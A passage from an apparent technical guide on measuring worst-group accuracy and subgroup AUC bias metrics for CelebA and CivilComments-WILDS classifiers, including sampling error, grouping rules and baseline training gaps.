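Most of the main results reported on CelebA depend on the 180 test photographs of blond men. Each photograph accounts for 0.56 percentage points of the accuracy for this group, and sampling error adds further uncertainty. Misclassifying all 180 would lower a classifier's accuracy on men as a whole by only 2.3 points.

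### Other groupings of CivilComments

Sixteen overlapping groups are awkward for methods that put each example in exactly one group. Several papers therefore use four groups, made by crossing toxicity with a single yes-or-no question about identity that varies from paper to paper.

Idrissi and colleagues group comments by whether they mention any of the eight identities. Their training data contains 17,784 toxic and 90,337 non-toxic comments that do, and 12,731 toxic and 148,186 non-toxic comments that don't. The WILDS files include a broader "any identity" column, which covers all the identities in the original data. A comment that mentions only Asian people is therefore marked as mentioning an identity in that column, but not under the eight-identity definition.

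In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) group comments by toxicity and by whether they mention Christianity, the only identity they use. Their smallest group, toxic comments that mention Christians, has 2,446 of the 269,038 training comments. They chose this identity because mentioning it is associated with non-toxicity. In CivilComments-WILDS, about 9% of the comments that mention Christians are toxic, compared with 11% of all training comments. A model that learns this association will tend to miss toxic comments that mention Christians.

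Koh and colleagues also tried four groups based on mentions of Black people, because among the non-toxic groups, the balanced model had done worst on comments that mention them. Mentions of Black people are associated with toxicity, unlike mentions of Christianity, so the typical error is to flag a harmless comment. The choice between Christian and Black identity therefore affects which kind of error the benchmark is most likely to expose.

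*Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) divides CivilComments into finer groups. It separates mentions of transgender people from mentions of homosexual people, and gives comments with no reference to gender, race, religion or sexual orientation their own category. The paper uses the dataset to test a method for estimating how much more common a condition is in one population than in another, treating toxicity as the condition. The estimated rates were highest for comments about transgender, Black, Muslim and homosexual people. The study estimates how common toxicity is rather than how accurate a classifier is, but an evaluator can use the same groups to check whether a classifier with a good LGBTQ score does poorly on comments about transgender people. The smaller groups would make each estimate less certain.

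### Training groups and scoring groups

A paper that mentions four groups may have used them only for training. Idrissi and colleagues introduce their any-identity groups to train with group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), which minimizes the worst group's loss. Koh and colleagues trained models on the four groups based on Black identity but scored them on the usual 16. Accuracy improved slightly on the two Black groups and fell on some others, such as non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people, so scoring only the four training groups would have missed part of the effect.

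Sagawa and colleagues also changed the training groups in CelebA to test whether group DRO needs exactly the right groups. They replaced "Male" with "Wearing Lipstick" and added four attributes they considered irrelevant ("Eyeglasses", "Smiling", "Double Chin" and "Oval Face"). With hair colour, that makes six yes-or-no attributes and $2^6 = 64$ training groups. The model reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% after training on those four and 37.8% after standard training with the same strong regularization. Its accuracy on the worst of the 64 groups could be much lower.

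### Other attribute pairs in CelebA

Some CelebA studies predict attributes other than hair colour. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer the internal representations of image models, uses "Male" as the label to predict and treats other attributes as possible confounders. It reports how many training photographs have each attribute and what share of those are also labelled "Male". The last column here is calculated from those two figures.

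| Attribute | Training photographs | Also "Male" | Not "Male" (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustache | 6,642 | 99.96% | 2 or 3 |
| Goatee | 10,337 | 99.90% | about 10 |
| 5 o'Clock Shadow | 18,177 | 99.91% | about 16 |
| Wearing Necktie | 11,890 | 99.76% | about 29 |
| Double Chin | 7,571 | 87.91% | about 915 |
| Gray Hair | 6,896 | 85.13% | about 1,025 |

Crossing "Mustache" with "Male" would be a poor basis for a benchmark. The test set has 772 photographs of people with a moustache, and fewer than one would be expected to show a woman if the proportion is the same as in the training set. Worst-group accuracy would then either be undefined for that group or depend on a single image. Gray hair works better because the training set has roughly a thousand photographs of women with gray hair.

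*Attractive* is another common target, though the label records the annotators' taste. In the training set of *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022), which proposes a way to reduce bias in image datasets, annotators labeled 67.91% of the women and 27.93% of the men attractive. Since about 42% of CelebA's photographs show men, men labeled attractive make up roughly 12% of the images. The paper's test set of 20,000 photographs should contain about 2,300 of them, nearly 13 times the number of blond men in the standard test set.

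### How the score changes with the rule

The accuracies from *Just Train Twice* make it possible to apply several rules to one model on one test set.

| Rule | Lowest accuracy | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Eight identities, not split by toxicity | 74.6% | Black |
| Any of the eight identities, split by toxicity | about 66% | Toxic |
| Seven identities without Christian, split by toxicity | 62.1% | Toxic, Muslim |
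| Eight identities, split by toxicity | 57.4% | Toxic, Christian |

The 66% figure is an approximation that counts a comment once for each identity it mentions and leaves out comments that mention none. The full four-group rule also scores those comments, so the result would be lower if the model misses an even larger share of the toxic ones among them.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. A group's accuracy cannot be lower than that of its worst part, so dividing groups more finely can lower the worst-group score or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. The same is true of adding a group. A model that scores 66% on broad groups is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 57% on narrow ones.

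Even when the groups are defined by the same rule, two models can have equal scores on different groups. The standard model in *Just Train Twice* has an accuracy of 57.4% on toxic comments that mention Christians. Koh and colleagues' standard model has the same accuracy on comments that mention other religions, one of its weakest groups. It helps if a report names the worst group and gives its size.

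Tables that collect results from several papers can mix different ways of forming groups. *ProME*, for example, uses the published results of earlier methods "under their original protocols" in its main comparison, and uses matched settings only in its controlled studies. An evaluator has to check how each original paper formed its groups before treating a difference of a few points in such a table as progress.

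### Intersections of attributes

A classifier can be equally accurate for men and women, and for younger and older people, and still fail on a combination of gender and age, a problem known as fairness gerrymandering. For example, in a test set with equal numbers of young women, older women, young men and older men, a classifier might be right about every young woman and every older man and wrong about everyone else. Its accuracy would be 50% on women, on men, on the young and on the old, so comparisons by gender or by age would show no gap.

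Because the groups in CivilComments-WILDS overlap, a model's failures on comments that mention two identities only slightly lower its accuracy on each group. If 5% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people also mention LGBTQ people, and a model gets all of those wrong, its accuracy on the whole group falls by at most five points. To measure this failure directly, an evaluator would have to score the comments that mention both identities as a separate group.

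Koh and colleagues considered grouping comments by every combination of identities and label, but concluded that the dataset is too small. Eight yes-or-no identities and two labels give $2^9 = 512$ combinations. If the test set resembles the training set, it has about 8,800 toxic comments that mention at least one of the eight identities, an average of 35 for each possible combination of mentions. The comments are spread very unevenly, so many combinations would have only a handful or none. Koh and colleagues trained a group DRO model on all 512 groups, and it performed about as well as their other group DRO models, but they scored it on the usual 16 groups. For rare combinations, they suggest writing test comments from templates, which would bring back the artificial sentences that CivilComments was meant to replace.

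Groups in CelebA become small even sooner. Dividing the 180 blond men in the test set by the "Young" and "Eyeglasses" attributes gives four groups with an average of 45 photographs each.

Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, audited intersectional groups on CelebA and two other face datasets. Their task is to classify gender, so "Male" is the label and hair colour isn't used. They measure accuracy for demographic attributes such as age, then for "contextual" attributes, and finally for combinations of the two. On CelebA, the contextual attributes include blur, eyeglasses, hats, facial hair and makeup. They rank the combinations by how far accuracy falls below overall accuracy, excluding any with fewer than $m$ photographs.

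On CelebA, ResNet-50, a widely used image network, correctly classified 98.94% of all photographs and 91.43% of those in its worst combination. ViT-B/16, a newer type of network, reached 98.73% and 90.57%. These gaps of about eight points are much smaller than those on the other two datasets, where ResNet-50's gap was 21 points on FairFace and 26 points on UTKFace.

The paper does not give the value of $m$, the sizes of the groups or the attributes that make up CelebA's worst combination. An accuracy of 91.43% requires a group of at least 35 photographs, with 32 classified correctly, and 90.57% requires at least 53, with 48 correct. If the 91.43% group has only 35 photographs, the whole gap for ResNet-50 comes from three misclassified photographs, and one more correct answer would narrow it by almost three points.

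The audit also reports that ResNet-50's accuracy on blurry photographs as a whole was 89.31%, which is lower than the 91.43% for its reported worst combination. If an evaluator divides the blurry photographs by age, at least one of the resulting groups must have an accuracy of 89.31% or lower. So if both figures come from the same test photographs, the reported combination is not the worst one that exists. Either the minimum size excluded the lower-accuracy combination, or the audit did not combine blur with the demographic attributes.

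Aslam and colleagues also define their combinations differently from the four standard groups. They use race, age, illumination, image quality and facial accessories, as far as a dataset records these, and do not split the combinations by the true label. A combination's accuracy therefore averages over men and women, and can hide a high error rate for one of them. For all these reasons, the 91.43% is not comparable to the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues' standard model scored on blond men, even though both are worst-group accuracies of a ResNet-50 on CelebA.

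## Choosing accuracy and ranking metrics and estimating their error

Once the groups are fixed, an evaluator can use accuracy metrics, which count correct decisions at one threshold, or ranking metrics, which measure how often a positive example scores higher than a negative one. Both are estimates from a limited test set, and in the smallest groups they can be off by several points.

### Worst-group accuracy in symbols

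Write $A_a = 1$ when an example belongs to subgroup $a$, $Y$ for its true label and $\hat Y$ for the classifier's decision. The accuracy in the group with label $y$ is

$$\mathrm{acc}(a, y) = \Pr(\hat Y = y \mid A_a = 1, Y = y).$$

For $y = 1$ this is the subgroup's true positive rate, $\mathrm{TPR}_a$, and for $y = 0$ it is the true negative rate, $\mathrm{TNR}_a$. Worst-group accuracy is therefore

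$$\min_{a,\,y}\ \mathrm{acc}(a, y) = \min_a\ \min(\mathrm{TPR}_a, \mathrm{TNR}_a).$$

Here $a$ is one of the eight identities on CivilComments-WILDS, and either men or women on CelebA. A worst-group accuracy of 80% means that every subgroup has a true positive rate and a true negative rate of at least 80%.

Worst-group accuracy depends on the threshold, as do the rates it is computed from. The standard CivilComments model from *Just Train Twice* is least accurate on toxic groups, so lowering the threshold might raise its worst-group accuracy by several points without changing the model's scores.

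Worst-group accuracy also does not reflect how common each label is. Suppose a hair-colour classifier correctly classifies 90% of the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set and 90% of the 7,535 other men. It finds 162 blond men but also labels about 754 other men as blond, so its precision for men (the share of its positive answers that are correct) is only 18%. Lingenfelter and Hand, in *Improving Evaluation of Facial Attribute Prediction Models*, demonstrate the problem across CelebA's 40 attributes. They trained a model whose balanced accuracy (the mean of the true positive and true negative rates) was 88.4%, close to the best published result, but whose average precision was only 58.6%. They recommend reporting the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, separately for each attribute.

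### Ranking metrics

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An evaluator can compute it by comparing every positive example with every negative one and taking the share of pairs in which the positive scores higher, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two classes perfectly, and random scores give about 0.5.

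An AUC computed only within a subgroup would not reveal that all the subgroup's scores are too high, because raising every score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. Borkan and colleagues therefore also compare the subgroup with the "background", which is all comments that do not mention the identity. They define three AUCs and two average equality gaps:

| Metric | Scores it compares | Fault it detects |
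|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Toxic and non-toxic comments in the subgroup | The model cannot tell the two apart within the subgroup |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Toxic background comments and non-toxic subgroup comments | Harmless comments about the identity score too high, which leads to false positives |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Non-toxic background comments and toxic subgroup comments | Toxic comments about the identity score too low, which leads to false negatives |
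| Positive average equality gap | Toxic comments in the subgroup and in the background | The subgroup's toxic comments score higher or lower than others |
| Negative average equality gap | Non-toxic comments in the subgroup and in the background | The subgroup's non-toxic comments score higher or lower than others |

For the gaps, the ideal is that neither side tends to score higher. If $S_g$ is the score of a random subgroup comment and $S_b$ that of a random background comment with the same label, then without ties

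$$\text{gap} = \Pr(S_g > S_b) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The gap ranges from −0.5 to +0.5 and is positive when the subgroup's scores tend to be higher. Both gaps are zero if equalized odds holds at every threshold, but a zero gap guarantees equal rates only at some threshold. The pairwise definition is the safer one to implement, because the integral formula that Borkan and colleagues print for the positive gap, and describe as equivalent, has the opposite sign to their published results.

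### An example with ten comments

Suppose a model gives ten comments these scores:

| | Toxic | Non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Subgroup | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.7, 0.3 |

Within the subgroup, both toxic comments score higher than both non-toxic ones, so all four pairs are in order and the subgroup AUC is 1. The BPSN AUC compares the three toxic background comments with the two non-toxic subgroup comments. Five of the six pairs are in order, but the non-toxic comment at 0.7 scores higher than the toxic one at 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6. The BNSP AUC is 1 because both toxic subgroup comments score higher than all three non-toxic background comments.

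The toxic subgroup comment at 0.95 scores higher than all three toxic background comments, and the one at 0.85 scores higher than two of them. The subgroup comment scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the positive gap is 5/6 − 1/2 = +1/3. Among the non-toxic comments, the subgroup score of 0.7 is higher than all three background scores and the subgroup score of 0.3 is higher than two, so the negative gap is also +1/3. The model separates toxic from non-toxic comments well in the subgroup, but its scores there are too high.

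No single threshold works for everyone. The background needs one between 0.4 and 0.6, and the subgroup needs one between 0.7 and 0.85.

| Threshold | Background TPR | Background TNR | Subgroup TPR | Subgroup TNR | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.65 | 67% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

A threshold of 0.65 flags the harmless subgroup comment, which scores 0.7, and misses the toxic background comment, which scores 0.6. Moving the threshold can correct either error but not both, because the harmless comment scores higher than the toxic one. The overall AUC barely reflects this problem. It is 0.96 because 24 of the 25 pairs are in the right order.

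### How the five metrics respond to different faults

Borkan and colleagues simulated score distributions with known faults and computed all five metrics:

| Simulated fault in the subgroup | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive gap | Negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores slightly too high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| Scores much too high | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
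| Scores much too low | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Toxic and non-toxic scores too close together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | +0.48 |
| Scores more spread out, classes still separate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Scores more spread out, classes overlapping | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | +0.03 | −0.03 |

None of the five values changed when they repeated the second simulation with many more toxic than non-toxic comments in the subgroup. This matters for CivilComments because the share of toxic comments differs greatly between identities.

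In the first row, a well-chosen threshold separates the classes almost perfectly, and only the gaps are far from their ideal values. Such a shift can still matter if moderators read comments in order of score. The fifth row shows a difference that none of the five metrics reflects.

### The audit of Perspective

Borkan and colleagues used these metrics to compare two versions of the toxicity model behind Perspective, Jigsaw's moderation service. Jigsaw had trained the later version, TOXICITY@6, with extra harmless examples that contained identity terms. On the 77,000 template sentences from the earlier work by Dixon and colleagues, the change was large for the terms that had done worst:

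| Term | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, later version | Negative gap, first version | Negative gap, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | +0.50 | +0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | +0.47 | +0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | +0.41 | +0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | +0.35 | +0.41 |

A BPSN AUC of 0.43 means that a harmless sentence with the word "homosexual" outscored a toxic sentence without it more often than not. The subgroup AUC for the same term was 0.98, so the first version almost always ranked toxic sentences with the word above harmless ones with it, but scored both too high. The later version usually scored harmless sentences with these terms below toxic sentences without them. The negative gaps hardly fell, however, and the one for "bisexual" rose, so harmless sentences with these terms still scored higher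 than other harmless sentences.

Results on real comments were less encouraging, and Jigsaw described them as mixed in its slides for a talk at Data Council, a conference for data engineers. On comments shorter than 100 characters, the later version did better for most identities, with exceptions such as Black and Asian, for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples. On comments of all lengths, the two versions differed little.

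The correction may not have carried over to longer comments. Longer comments may also have had less bias to correct, since the first version's bias was worst on short comments and Jigsaw had added most of its new examples there. Either way, an evaluator who used only the templates would have concluded that the problem was mostly solved.

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped taking new access requests in February. Once the service closes at the end of the month, outside researchers won't be able to use it to repeat the audit. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for language and social-media research and for evaluating large language models.

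*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) applies the three AUCs to language models whose weights have been compressed to save memory. The experiment asks each model whether each of 4,141 comments is toxic and compares the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No". The combined bias AUC was about 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B but 0.487 for Gemma-7B, roughly what random scores would give. A model that cannot rank the comments can still have small equality gaps, so those gaps mean little without the AUCs.

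### Why Jigsaw abandoned pinned AUC

The three AUCs replaced pinned AUC, an earlier metric from the same team. To compute pinned AUC for an identity, an evaluator mixes the comments that mention it with an equally large random sample of the whole test set, then calculates one AUC on the mixture. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), also from that team, shows that the result depends on the share of toxic comments in the subgroup as well as on the model.

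They split the pinned AUC into a weighted average of four AUCs. One compares comments in the random sample with each other, one is the subgroup AUC, and the other two are close to the BPSN and BNSP AUCs. Each weight is the share of toxic–non-toxic pairs of that kind. If the toxic share is $\pi$ in the random sample and $\pi_g$ in the subgroup, the weight on the BPSN-like term is

$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\pi_g)}{(\pi+\pi_g)(2-\pi-\pi_g)} .$$

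On the templates, both shares are one half and all four weights are 25%. The developers then randomly removed half of the harmless sentences containing "gay", which left 1,136 of 1,514 sentences and raised the toxic share to two thirds. This reduced the weight on the BPSN-like term to 17%. The first Perspective model had scored poorly on that term, so its pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91 even though the model had not changed.

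The distortion would be larger on CivilComments. With an overall toxic share of 11%, the BPSN-like term would have a weight of about 27% for comments that mention Christians but 11% for comments that mention Black people, which are more often toxic. The same tendency to over-flag harmless comments would therefore count less than half as much for comments that mention Black people. An evaluator could only prevent this by balancing the classes in every subgroup, which means discarding real data.

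### The Kaggle competition's combined score

A competition needs one number to rank its entries. More than 3,000 teams took part in Jigsaw's, and the score combined the overall AUC with the three bias AUCs. *Determination of toxic comments and unintended model bias minimization using Deep learning* (2023) gives the formula as

$$\text{score} = w_0\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{overall}} + \sum_{a=1}^{3} w_a\, M_p(m_{s,a}), \qquad M_p(m_s) = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} m_s^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} .$$

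Here $m_{s,a}$ is the value of bias AUC number $a$ for identity $s$, and $N$ is 9. All four weights are 0.25. The power $p$ is −5, which gives low values more influence than an ordinary average does. If eight identities have a BPSN AUC of 0.9 and the ninth has 0.6, the ordinary mean is 0.867 and the power mean is 0.806.

Even so, this failure lowers the final score by only $0.25 \times (0.9 - 0.806)$, or 0.023 points, compared with a model that has 0.9 for all nine identities. Slightly better results elsewhere could make up for it.

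Papers also use similar names for different quantities. In *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019), "Generalized Mean AUC" is the power mean of the nine subgroup AUCs alone, so it would not fall if a model scored every comment about gay people too high.

A widely used copy of the competition has a more serious discrepancy. *MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 75 former Kaggle competitions, and its public ranking has entries as recent as February 2026. Its grading code for this competition, *mlebench/competitions/jigsaw-unintended-bias-in-toxicity-classification/grade.py*, rounds each prediction to 0 or 1 before computing the AUCs. An AUC on rounded predictions is the mean of the true positive and true negative rates at a threshold of 0.5. In the ten-comment example, rounding would reduce the subgroup AUC from 1 to 0.75. The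 benchmark's list of known issues does not include this rounding. Scores from this grader are not comparable with scores computed from unrounded predictions.

### Why WILDS replaced the score, and what it lost

After consulting the dataset's creators, Koh and colleagues replaced the combined score with worst-group accuracy, mainly for simplicity. They also object that a subgroup AUC can mislead because it assumes that the classifier could use a separate threshold for each subgroup. In the ten-comment example, the subgroup AUC is a perfect 1, but a site that used a threshold of 0.5 for all comments would remove half of the subgroup's harmless comments.

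That objection applies only to the subgroup AUC. The BPSN and BNSP AUCs compare comments in the subgroup with comments outside it, so they do reflect the shift. Koh and colleagues also say the competition score includes pinned AUC, but the formula contains the three AUCs that replaced it. The argument for simplicity still holds, since "69% of toxic comments about Christians caught" is far easier to understand than a mean of power means.

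Koh and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of worst-group accuracy. One is that it weights false positives and false negatives equally, though a moderator may consider one worse. Their balanced model, for example, is least accurate on toxic comments that mention Christians. But suppose a site considers wrongly flagging a harmless comment twice as bad as missing a toxic one, and so scores each identity by adding twice the false positive rate to the false negative rate. By that measure, the same model does best on comments that mention Christians and worst on comments that mention Black people.

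Another drawback is the need for yes-or-no labels, since a rule other than the majority vote would move some comments between groups.

The most fundamental drawback is that error rates can differ between identities even when the classifier makes the best possible prediction for every comment. For example, suppose half the comments about one identity have a 90% chance of being toxic and the other half a 10% chance, while for a second identity the chances are 60% and 40%. A classifier that knows these probabilities exactly and flags everything above 50% catches 90% of the toxic comments about the first identity and 60% of those about the second, and it could not do better using the text alone. Researchers call this infra-marginality. Equal rates therefore don't prove equal treatment, and a low detection rate may partly reflect harder cases. Koh and colleagues wanted to check how well a model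 could do on each identity if trained on that identity alone, but there were too few comments. Less than 4% of the training comments mention Black people, for example.

A thorough evaluation reports both kinds of metric because they fail in different ways. The AUCs and equality gaps describe the classifier's scores, while the true positive and true negative rates at a stated threshold describe what users would experience.

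### How far one group's accuracy can be off

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different result. If a group has $n$ independent examples and the classifier is right on a share $\hat a$ of them, the usual approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat a (1-\hat a)}{n}} .$$

For blond men in CelebA, $n$ is 180. At an accuracy of 41%, the standard error is 0.037, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points either way, from 34% to 48%. The gap to the 94.8% average is far too large to be sampling error, but a difference of three points between two published results could easily be. Because the interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of $n$, narrowing it to 2 points either way would take about 2,300 photographs of blond men.

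The groups in CivilComments-WILDS are larger. At an accuracy of 57.4%, the interval is ±4.3 points for the 520 toxic comments that mention other religions and ±2.7 points for the 1,260 that mention Christians. The interval for the 14,179 non-toxic comments that mention women is ±0.4 points at an accuracy near 95%.

The formula fails when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If a classifier classifies all 180 blond men correctly, the formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from 97.9% to 100%.

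The formula also assumes that the examples are independent, but CelebA has about 20 photographs per person. A classifier that misses one photograph of a blond actor will probably miss others of him. Suppose the 180 photographs show 36 men, five times each, and the correlation between results for the same man is 0.3. The variance then grows by a factor of $1 + (5-1)\times 0.3 = 2.2$, which raises the margin of error from 7 points to nearly 11. CivilComments has a milder form of the problem because many comments respond to the same article.

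### Why the lowest of many estimates tends to be too low

Worst-group accuracy has an error of its own, because it picks out the lowest of several uncertain numbers. The group that comes last is often one that really is weak and was also unlucky in its test examples. If $\hat a_g$ is the measured accuracy in group $g$ and $a_g$ the true one, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_g \hat a_g\big] \le \min_g a_g .$$

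If a model's true accuracy is exactly 70% in each of 16 separate groups of 500 comments, the standard error in each group is about 2 points. The lowest of 16 independent normal values is on average 1.77 standard errors below the mean, so the expected measured accuracy of the worst group is about 66.4%. The measured accuracies of the best and worst groups would differ by about 7 points on average, even though the true accuracy is the same in every group.

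Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that sampling error makes all the common summaries of disparity they examined overstate the true disparity, most of all when some groups are small. These summaries include the difference between the highest and lowest group and the average distance from the mean. For the variance between groups, the excess is on average exactly the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, so an evaluator can subtract it. On a dataset of personal incomes often used for fairness tests, the uncorrected summaries suggested significant disparities, but the corrected one did not.

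The same correction gives a different result for CivilComments. The standard model in *Just Train Twice* has accuracies from 57.4% to 74.6% in the eight toxic groups, with a variance of 31.2 (in squared percentage points). The squared standard errors, calculated from the group sizes, average 1.7. Sampling error therefore explains about 5% of the variance, and the rest reflects the model and the comments. This estimate treats the groups as independent, which is only roughly right because they overlap.

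The problem hardly arises on the standard CelebA task, because classifiers score so much lower on blond men than on the other groups that chance will not change which group scores lowest. It matters more when several groups have similarly low scores, as they tend to after a method has narrowed the gap, or when an audit searches through hundreds of combinations of attributes.

The results in *WILDS* fit this account. The validation set is about a third the size of the test set, so its groups are smaller and its worst-group accuracy should be lower. Koh and colleagues' standard model has nearly the same average accuracy on both (92.3% and 92.2%), but its worst-group accuracy is 50.5% on the validation set and 56.0% on the test set. The validation figure is lower for six of their seven training methods. This evidence is only suggestive, because all seven methods use the same two sets, and one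 unusually hard group in the validation set could have the same effect.

### Bootstrap intervals

There is no equally simple formula for the error of an AUC or an equality gap, so evaluators often use the bootstrap. They draw a new test set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, and compute the metric on it. They repeat this a thousand times or more and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For CelebA, it is better to draw people and include all of each person's photographs, because photographs of the same person are similar.

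The bootstrap works poorly for the minimum score across groups or for the difference between the best and worst groups. Sampling noise in the original test set already lowers the minimum, and resampling adds more noise, which lowers it further. Lum and colleagues found that 95% bootstrap intervals miss the true disparity far more than 5% of the time. They developed an estimate of the variance between groups that corrects for both sources of noise.

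A simpler option is to give an interval for every group and widen it to allow for the number of groups. With 16 groups, replacing 1.96 in the formula with about 2.95 keeps the chance that at least one interval misses its true value to roughly 5%. Another option is to choose the worst group on the validation set and report that group's accuracy on the test set. The test examples played no part in the choice, so the estimate is not biased downwards. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) follows this order on Waterbirds, choosing the group to study before measuring how the model responds to changed backgrounds in held-out images.

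### Variation between training runs

Training usually starts with some parameters set at random and presents the examples in a random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. Two runs with different seeds can have almost the same average accuracy but very different results in a small group. Across five runs of the standard CivilComments model, Koh and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for worst-group accuracy.

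With five runs, the mean worst-group accuracy of 56.0% has a 95% interval of about ±4.5 points. With three, the interval would be about ±9 points, assuming the same standard deviation. More seeds reduce only the uncertainty from variation between runs. All the runs use the same test comments, so adding runs would not show whether those comments are unusually hard.

An evaluator can also average over seeds in two ways. One is to average the lowest group score from each run, and the other is to average each group's score over the runs and take the lowest average. The first result is never higher than the second, and it is lower when the worst group changes from run to run. The difference is small for the balanced model (69.1% versus 69.2%) but can be larger in other cases.

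The number after a "±" sign also means different things in different sources. Koh and colleagues report the standard deviation between runs, while the MLE-bench guidelines call for at least three runs and the standard error of their mean. With three runs, the standard error is 58% of the standard deviation, so the same results look less variable.

A full table of groups avoids many of these problems. If it lists each group's number of examples, accuracy and confidence interval, along with the threshold and the number of runs, readers can see whether one group is clearly the worst or several are close to the bottom. Unlike a single worst-group figure, such a table also lets readers calculate precision, weigh false positives and false negatives for their own use, or apply another grouping.

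## Training a baseline and finding what causes its gap

When a baseline from standard training does much worse on one group than on average, the gap can have four causes, which often occur together: one of the two labels is rare, the group has too few examples, the model relies on a spurious correlation, or the group's cases are harder to judge. Each cause needs a different remedy, so an evaluator should test for all four before choosing a remedy.

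### The usual models and their first published gaps

The usual baseline for CelebA is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects, and then fine-tuned to recognise blond hair. For CivilComments, the usual choice is the language model BERT or DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate it.

The first published gaps date from 2019 and 2020. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA that was 94.8% accurate on average but 41.1% accurate in the worst group, a gap of almost 54 points. Koh and colleagues trained a DistilBERT on CivilComments-WILDS that was 92.2% accurate on average and 56.0% in the worst group, a gap of 36 points. They trained it for up to five passes through the data and cut each comment off after 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), which shortened only about one comment in 2,000.

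### Where the error arises on CelebA

Training accuracy shows whether a model never learned a group, or learned it and then failed on new examples. Sagawa and colleagues report it for three versions of the CelebA baseline:

| Version | Training, average | Training, worst group | Test, average | Test, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, long training | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
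| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 40.4% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Training stopped early | 91.3% | 14.2% | 94.6% | 25.0% |

With the usual settings, the model misclassified at most two of the 1,387 training photographs of blond men but most of the blond men in the test set, so the gap arose in generalization. Giving blond men more weight in training can do little for such a model, because it has almost no loss left to reduce on them. Group DRO with the same settings also scored 41.1%.

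In the other two versions, the gap already appears on the training data. The penalty or early stopping kept the model from fitting every photograph, and it fit those of blond men poorly because they hardly affect the average loss. Giving blond men more weight can help here.

One explanation for the first pattern is that large networks tend towards solutions that need little memorization. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) takes this explanation from earlier work. A model that treats "man" as evidence against "blond" needs to memorize only the blond men. It can memorize those in the training photographs, but it can apply only the general rule to a new blond man.

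The table also shows how much a baseline depends on its settings. The three test averages are within about a point of each other, but worst-group accuracy ranges from 25.0% to 41.1%. When Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalties and stopped training at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy, the baseline reached 47.8%. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets, reports 57.6% from standard training. That result came from trying 16 random settings and keeping the one that did best on the worse of the two classes, a selection method that needs no group labels. A new method's gain would appear about 33 points larger if it were compared with the weakest of these baselines instead of the strongest.

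The stopping rule alone can account for much of such a difference. Yang and colleagues compared several rules with an ideal one that always stops at the highest worst-group accuracy. Averaged over many methods, stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 18.6 points below the ideal on CelebA and 13.7 points below it on CivilComments. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worse class reduced these gaps to 5.0 and 3.2 points.

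### Testing for class imbalance

The baseline CivilComments model is least accurate on toxic comments, which are rare in its training data. When Koh and colleagues trained a model on toxic and non-toxic comments sampled equally often, without using the identity labels, average accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.8%, but worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% to 69.2%. The gap shrank from 36 points to 21. Much of the original gap therefore came from the rarity of toxic comments, whatever identity they mentioned.

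A short calculation shows why balancing has this effect. If toxic comments make up a share $\pi$ of the data, and an ideal model gives a comment the probability $p$ of being toxic, then after balancing it gives the probability $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} .$$

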